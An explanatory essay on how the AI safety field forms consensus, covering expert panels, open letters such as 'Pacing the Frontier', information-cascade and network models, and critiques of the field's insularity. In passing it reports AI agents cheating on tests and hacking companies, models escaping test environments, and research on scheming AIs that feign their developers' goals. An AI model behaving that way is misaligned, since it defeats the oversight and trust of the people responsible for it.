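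The conference's ties to industry are a bigger obstacle. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, and many of their employees attend and some help lead it. Bommasani believes conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they do in peer review. But a reviewer can decline to judge a colleague's paper, whereas a regulatory threshold affects every large developer at once. If everyone with a stake in it stepped aside, much of the relevant expertise would be lost.

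The UN has set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, modeled partly on the IPCC, and has published the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Bommasani wrote his proposal before the panel existed. He later added that its function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN might jeopardize it.

### Four short statements

An assessment can take a hundred people many months. A statement needs a few sentences and people willing to sign them. These four received the most attention:

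| Statement | Demand | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio and Elon Musk | No leading developer paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain announced the Bletchley Park summit about a week later |
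| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, from Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | The leading companies carried on |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down | 1,134 AI company employees by 28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

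The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the pause letter, whose demand was the easiest of the four to check. By the autumn of 2023 it had clearly failed, and Musk had announced his own AI company in July. In its *Statement* (2026) on Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI, FLI acknowledged that nobody had heeded the letter. The letter may still have encouraged public debate, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of GPT-4 itself.

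The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, kept the extinction statement to 22 words. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Because it gives no probability, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign. It also proposes no measures, so executives could sign without having to stop anything. The British summit came soon afterwards, but the statement was at most one of several influences on it, since Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of three companies whose executives signed it a few days before its release.

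FLI's superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and controllably. A signer who expects such a consensus in five years is asking for a pause, while one who thinks it impossible is asking for a permanent ban. The statement also leaves open who would decide that scientists agreed, and whether 70% of them would be enough. If Bommasani is right that no process for forming a consensus exists, nobody could currently lift the ban in the way the signers propose.

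Governments often treat disagreement among experts as a reason to wait before regulating. Under this proposal, continued disagreement would instead keep the ban in place, and developers would have to persuade other scientists that their plans were safe. Sceptics of AI risk have a reason to reject the proposal, since a minority of worried experts could block the technology for decades.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

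Many employees of AI companies expect AI to take over much of AI research soon. In the statement of July 2026, they warned that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

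A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Of these 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jacob Coxon, who issued a public warning when he resigned in September, signed while still at Anthropic.

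Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, spoke of a "strong consensus" among rivals (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But only about 4% of employees had signed the statement by the first evening, according to a rough calculation from LinkedIn staff numbers reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Those who had not signed were not necessarily opposed, since some had probably not heard of the statement and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, a much larger share of whom signed. The statement had more than 1,300 signatures by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

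### How vague words gain signatures

Zvi thinks the statement said about as much as it could without losing important signers. He thinks it won wide support because it asks for preparation rather than action, uses the word "pace" (which upsets fewer people than "pause" or "stop"), and does not spell out how bad the outcome might be. People who disagree about the danger could therefore sign the same text, as they had with the open letter of 2015.

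Comments from four OpenAI employees show how differently people understood what they had signed:

- Leo Gao described a deadly race and wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive.
- Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
- Dean Ball did not know whether or when anyone should slow down, but thought it negligent to have no plan.
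- A researcher who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping".

A signature shows that a person wants the option of slowing down and is willing to say so, publicly or at least anonymously, but not that the person would use the option.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the text clause by clause. He objected most to its optimism about "AI's potential", which he thought an odd way to introduce something that might destroy civilisation. He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a member of the public might think of today's models escaping from test environments, while many signers would mean future machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Zvi also preferred that sentence, but thought the word "stop" would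 have driven many signers away.

Both are probably right. Soares's version would have made its signers' fears clearer to the government, but fewer people would have signed it, and perhaps neither company would have endorsed it. The weaker text also let employees who had worried in private see that hundreds of colleagues at competing companies shared at least part of their worry. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* became more hopeful about the future partly because so many people had signed.

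The effect on governments is less clear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported within two days that momentum for a pause or a way of pacing AI had reached a historic high, and Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down. In September, the sponsors of three state AI laws also called for coordinated pacing. But the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies, so these incidents may have influenced the sponsors more than the signatures did. The US also proposed exchanging alerts with China that month, but this would not give anyone the means to slow development.

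### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised another statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the centre's 2023 warning. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a founder of FLI. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

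The two sides share many of the same fears but disagree about how to respond. Anthropic has long argued that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, people who care about safety should be among the leaders. Its critics answer that another competitor speeds up the race, and the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July could reply that they had asked for the coordination that would let everyone slow down together.

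The November signers were also divided. Some were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly. An accelerationist might think that Anthropic exaggerates the danger for commercial gain, while a safety researcher might think that it describes the danger correctly but does far too little about it. Both can sign a statement that the company is not safe. More than 1,000 people signed, so Anthropic has many critics, but they may not want the same policy.

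### Agreement that outsiders can check

Few officials can judge for themselves whether a future AI system might deceive its developers, but they can check who took part in an assessment, what evidence it used and how many people disagreed. An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true. Both are slow because they have to settle questions among people who don't trust one another's judgement. The writer is very worried about AI but would still keep this standard for policy, because a government that felt free to act on speculation would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

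The drawback of the standard is delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and the first IPCC assessment came 94 years later. AI changes faster than researchers can study it. When METR tried to repeat an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, so many participants avoided working without AI that the design failed. The essay expresses hope that each new model also brings new evidence, so scientists might agree much sooner than they did about the climate.

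Signed statements are faster and can help officials who already want to act. A reader of Zvi's post who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote that credible public signals "give them cover" to consider more options. Another reader recalled that the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence on policy, even though they had built the bomb.

People may think a joint statement shows more agreement than it does. Zvi complained that opponents of "Pacing the Frontier" immediately treated it as a demand for a slowdown. Supporters can make the same mistake, and a minister who relies on them may feel misled when the signers start to argue about an actual ban. The organisers could have reduced this risk by also asking each signer whether AI development should slow down now, and publishing the answers. If 300 had said yes and 800 had said no or not yet, the request for better tools would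 have been no weaker, because all of them supported it. The government would also have known how many of the people building AI thought it was already time to use those tools.

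## How a field can agree too early

Premature consensus is agreement that a group reaches before the evidence supports it and that then discourages work on alternatives. It can happen even if everyone is careful and honest. Someone deciding whether to sign an open letter can usually see who has already signed, and can reasonably count a respected colleague's name as evidence. But if everyone does this, a list of a thousand names may reflect the judgement of only the first few signers.

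### Copying earlier choices

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a theoretical account of how a group can agree too early. In an information cascade, a person does best to copy earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose researchers choose in turn between two answers, A and B, which seem equally likely at first. Each researcher has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not the evidence behind the choice, and anyone who finds both answers equally likely tosses a coin:

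1. The first researcher follows their own evidence.
2. The second can infer the first one's evidence from that choice. If their own evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it doesn't, the two pieces cancel out and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two both chose A, the third chooses A as well, even with evidence for B. All things considered, A still has a 5/9 chance (about 56%) of being right.
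4. The fourth knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. They are in the same position as the third and also choose A, as does everyone after them.

If A is right, the first two researchers both choose it with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. They both choose B with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently, and the third researcher is in the same position as the first. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

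A single researcher would be wrong 33% of the time, and a group of a thousand who can see earlier choices does hardly better. After four people have chosen, about 95% of such groups are already in a cascade. If 25 researchers voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

Giving the first researcher slightly better evidence than the others can make the group wrong more often. If that evidence is right 70% of the time and everyone knows this, the second researcher copies the first without tossing a coin, and so does everybody else. The group is then wrong 30% of the time.

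Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a little more can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when each piece of evidence is right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. The chance rises to 98% if, on average, ten pieces of evidence have become public by then.

Real people also copy less than the theory predicts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues had students guess which of two urns a die roll had selected. Each student privately saw one ball, whose colour indicated the right urn two times in three, and saw all the earlier guesses before making their own. Cascades formed in all 60 sequences of 40 students but broke in 52, usually because someone trusted their own contrary evidence. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in 20% of cases, but after a right one broke,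 the next was wrong in only about 1%.

The students risked 90 cents a guess, and none had to defend their guesses to an employer or a funder. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who want to agree with their colleagues as well as to be right. These scientists can hold accurate beliefs and still act against them. The postdoc and the professor who studied AI risk in secret from each other were in much the same position.

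Cascades are more likely with signatures than with forecasts, because a yes-or-no choice hides most of what a person knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a result by the economist Lee that groups normally reach the right answer if people can choose from a continuous range. Someone who would have said 30% but says 25% after hearing the others still reveals something about their own evidence. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave probabilities and made their first forecasts alone, and they did not converge. Cascades are therefore a better explanation for a long list of signatures than for experts' estimates of the risk.

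### Sharing results too quickly

A field can also drop a good idea because its members share their results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives the example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one they understand well. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

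The new treatment is better, but by chance both tests go slightly against it. Each such result is 40% likely if the new treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse, so there is a 16% chance that both go against it. If all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic one goes from 66% to 46% confident that the new treatment is better. Nobody tests it again, and because they learn nothing about it from working on the old treatment, they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to 56% and she would have run another test.

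Zollman then simulated many such groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others they saw everyone's results. The rings settled on the better method more often, since a run of bad luck misled only a few people at a time, but they took much longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman's simulated researchers had been choosing between methods that work 50% and 50.1% of the time, a difference that is very hard to detect. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also small in large groups. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the ring was always right and the fully connected group was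 right 99.12% of the time. But the ring needed an average of 1,977 rounds of experiments, while the connected group needed 20.

Isolation helps only when a question is hard, with few researchers, little data and methods that are almost equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some researchers who are stubborn or who keep testing the less promising method than isolate people, because the group can then use all its data without giving up too soon. In a 2016 preprint, they called less communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but in the published version they say only that the results should make people less confident that the effect is common in real science.

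Parts of AI safety resemble the hard case, because researchers have only indirect evidence on whether a method would still align a system far more capable than people. If one disappointing paper led every group to drop the method, nobody would produce the results that might change their minds. Questions about today's models are easier, since researchers can test those models thousands of times, and there they have every reason to share results quickly.

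### Seeing other people's estimates

Experiments on guessing show a third way to go wrong. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the rest. They earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing.

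When students saw other people's estimates, the spread narrowed sharply and the students became more confident, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed. Suppose the true value is 20 and three people guess 10, 16 and 28. Their average is 18. After seeing each other's guesses, they say 17, 18 and 19. The average is still 18, and each person is closer to the truth, but the range no longer includes it. An official who heard only the second set of answers might rule out 20.

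Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found the opposite in groups where everyone had equal influence. They randomly assigned people to these equal networks, to networks with one person at the centre, or to a control group. In the equal networks, seeing other people's estimates made the group more accurate. People who were already close to the truth tended to revise less, so the others moved towards them. In the centralised networks, everybody moved towards the person in the middle, who was no more likely than anyone else to be right. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds.

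However, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) later reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants in total. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, they found that which network did better depended on the first guesses. If a few people guess far too high, they raise the plain average, and a group that gives extra weight to one random member will often do better. Otherwise, equal influence is usually preferable. Almaatouq and colleagues treat open discussion as relatively centralised, because talkative or stubborn people dominate it, and the Delphi method as relatively decentralised. Their results therefore imply that a Delphi study is not always better than a meeting.

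The experimenters could look up the answers to all these questions, but nobody can look up the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The nearest evidence from real research comes from biomedicine. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that published claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to hold up in later experiments if they came from centralised communities, because the original experiments had not been independent of each other. Ten papers by overlapping teams that use the same methods may provide little more evidence than two.

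### Ice sheets and mammograms

A search for agreement can make a danger look smaller, as it did at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Bommasani takes as a model for AI. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres for the end of the century. The new range left out any further acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because computer models could not yet simulate it and scientists did not agree on how large it might be.

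Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues objected in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the panel had set aside the most worrying uncertainty to give numbers that everyone could accept. They thought governments by then needed a full account of what might go wrong more than another show of agreement. The panel had stated the omission openly, but people quote a range more often than its footnotes. In 2013 the panel raised the top of its range to 82 centimetres, and in 2021 it said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

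People who accuse AI safety of premature consensus usually mean that the field exaggerates the danger. The ice sheets example shows that agreeing too early can also lead a field to understate it. A panel that includes only what existing tests can measure will tend to leave out abilities that nobody knows how to test for yet.

The US National Institutes of Health ran medical consensus conferences from 1977 to 2013. A panel of people with no published position on the question listened to experts for a day or two, drafted a statement overnight and presented it the next morning. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that most of these conferences came too late. The specialists had largely agreed already, so the panel publicised an existing consensus. Later panels received a systematic review of the evidence beforehand, which made it less clear what a few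 days of discussion added.

A panel that met while experts were still in dispute could fail to settle the question. In January 1997 one panel concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending routine mammograms to all women in their forties. Within two weeks the US Senate had voted 98 to 0 in favour of reconsidering, and by the end of March the National Cancer Institute was recommending the screening. An organiser therefore has only a short period in which a meeting is useful, after the evidence has become strong enough and before the experts no longer need the meeting.

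### The charge against AI safety

AI safety has several features that make early agreement likely. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a student who joins a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career with the community's help, goes to work for an AI company and reads the community's forums in their spare time. It argues that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. People who find the arguments convincing are the most likely to stay, and some of them later choose research topics, award grants and teach the next group of students.

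Much of the field's money comes from a few sources. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. A small circle of similar donors pays for much of the training of new researchers, including MATS, a mentoring programme that is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Researchers, funders and company employees often live in the same few cities and are friends, partners or former colleagues. By Transformer's account they generally handle these ties in good faith, but a researcher who disagrees with a funder may also be disagreeing with a friend.

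The community publishes much of its work on its own websites. Even professional alignment researchers have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, the larger forum it grew out of. Votes on such sites can also start a small cascade, since an early vote from an established member may move a comment to where more people see it and vote for it. David Krueger, who took part in McLean's interviews, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

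Transformer's most specific example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in the older field of language processing complain that newcomers reinvent that field's methods. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work on the subject. Hendrycks prefers other approaches, so he is not a neutral judge. The cutback suggests that the field may have put too much into one idea, but also that a leading group could change its mind.

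Some critics make a similar point about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. They compare this research with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. The critics say that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close-knit community that has argued that AGI and superintelligence could arrive soon. They want more rigorous experiments because they take the danger seriously.

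Pressure inside companies can have the opposite effect. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for publishing claims about AI's promise was much lower than for claims about its dangers. Another former employee said people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Published papers may therefore include too many alarming results from one group and too few from another, and anyone using them to estimate the risk has no obvious way to tell how far the two biases cancel out.

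### Deference to a few thinkers

Many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field, and four of McLean's interviewees complained that too many people adopt the views of a few leading figures. This matters even if those figures are unusually good thinkers. Suppose 25 people vote, each repeating the opinion of one of three writers, and each writer has eight or nine followers. If each writer is right two times in three, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about 26% of the time. With 25 independent opinions the figure was 4%, and the vote count alone doesn't show whether the opinions were independent.

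Some members of the community think that anyone who plans to spend a career on AI safety could and should have worked out the main strategic questions alone. Others reply that each of those questions could take a career, so everyone has to rely on somebody, and that the damage comes from presenting a borrowed opinion as one's own. The second group is surely right that some deference is unavoidable. Saying "I believe this because Yudkowsky does" would at least let others avoid counting Yudkowsky's opinion twice. But people often forget where they first met an idea, and a newcomer who wants a job has little reason to say that their views are second-hand.

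The shared reading can also limit which objections people take seriously. If newcomers have to accept most of *Superintelligence* before anyone will debate them, the people who remain will disagree about details but share its premises, so they may all overlook the same mistake.

### Disagreement within the field

Defenders can point out that researchers in the field still seem to disagree. Estimates of the risk at the Summit on Existential Security ran from 5% to 95%, and McLean's interviewees disagreed about whether to slow AI down. Some researchers took up safety before they had read Bostrom, or because they disliked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. Others, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had long careers in ordinary machine learning before turning to safety.

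This is good evidence that the whole field does not copy one opinion about the size of the risk, but it is weaker evidence about the underlying assumptions. Half of the Summit's guests gave a median date for AGI between 2031 and 2036, a narrow range for such an uncertain event, and the guests at The Curve all had to believe that AI would transform society. Selection can produce that kind of agreement even if none of the guests persuade each other.

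A selected group can still be right. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, who came mostly from outside the field, underestimated AI's progress more than the experts did. An outsider who dismissed rapid progress because an insular community believed in it would have made a bad forecast. The community's ties are a reason to check its arguments, especially those that events have not yet tested, but they don't show which arguments are wrong.

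### What waiting costs

Researchers also defend their habits as faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Working with people they already know saves time too, because nobody has to vet them. A researcher who expects AI to take over AI research within a year cannot wait for several rounds of review.

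Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations and thought it had no general solution, because the best choice depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more. It also matters how hard the decision would be to undo. A government that makes companies report incidents can drop the rule after a year if the reports prove useless, so fairly weak evidence is enough to start. If it gives one agency sole control of advanced AI, a mistake could be permanent. A weakness in the argument for speed is that people who expect AGI soonest have the strongest reason to skip outside review, yet the early date is one of the beliefs that outsiders most want to review.

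### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to record everyone's views before they talk. In the cascade example, if the first five researchers choose in secret, their majority is wrong 21% of the time, compared with about 4% if the first 25 do. Everyone after them can then safely copy the majority. MIT's Delphi study and the 2022 tournament both collected first answers separately. The dispute over the Summit's poll arose partly because some guests had read the memos first. Collecting first answers in secret cannot undo years of shared reading, but it keeps the meeting from adding to the problem.

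Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the best-informed people should ideally choose last, but that this order seldom arises by itself. A chair can arrange it by asking the most junior person to speak first. A senior researcher who disagrees with several earlier speakers will probably still use their own judgement, while a doctoral student who speaks after three famous professors may not.

Publishing dissent works because cascades are fragile. If a report explains why six of forty contributors rejected a conclusion, a reader with similar doubts has some evidence to build on. The Singapore Consensus recorded such a disagreement about loss of control in 2025, but the 2026 edition dropped the passage. But some dissenters have an interest in the outcome. An AI company could pay for research that casts doubt on every danger, and an official who would rather do nothing could cite it. Rosenstock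 and colleagues mention simulations in which some participants only want to sway the others. Well-connected groups did better than sparse ones in these simulations, presumably because honest researchers saw more honest data. Reports should therefore publish the dissenters' evidence and funding along with their conclusions.

Inviting the strongest critics is hard because organisers tend to think of critics they already know and like. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that critics and believers will not change each other's minds in eight weeks, but a critic can still be useful by noticing what everyone else has left out. A specialist in animal cognition, for example, might have recognised the parallel between research on AI scheming and earlier research on ape language before dozens of papers had appeared. To get that benefit, organisers would have to invite some people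 who reject the field's premises, and probably pay them, because they have little other reason to come.

Funding minority approaches is the remedy with the most support from the models. In simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, researchers sometimes tried the option that looked worse. Sparse networks did better when researchers did this 5% of the time, but fully connected networks did better when they did it 35% of the time. A community that explores enough can therefore share all its results. In Zollman's medical example, a grant that kept one of the four researchers on the new treatment for a few more rounds might have saved that treatment.

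A foundation with $100 million for AI safety could set aside $10 million for proposals that its usual reviewers reject. Other people would have to choose among these proposals, because the usual reviewers would pick the most conventional ones. The foundation would also need to accept in advance that most of the projects would fail. When one funder supplies a large share of a field's money, it influences the field roughly as the central person does in Becker's networks. A second funder with different advisers might therefore do more good than a larger budget for the first.

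Finally, people can agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* argue from different views, but their writers agreed on some actions in 2025. Nobody has to give up a minority view, so research on it can continue. But this kind of agreement can hide conformity, because people may publicly support a popular proposal that they privately doubt. Organisers can guard against this by asking each supporter to write down a reason before seeing anyone else's. If ten people support audits for ten different reasons, the proposal will probably survive one of those reasons being wrong, but if all ten cite the same paper, it depends on that paper being right.
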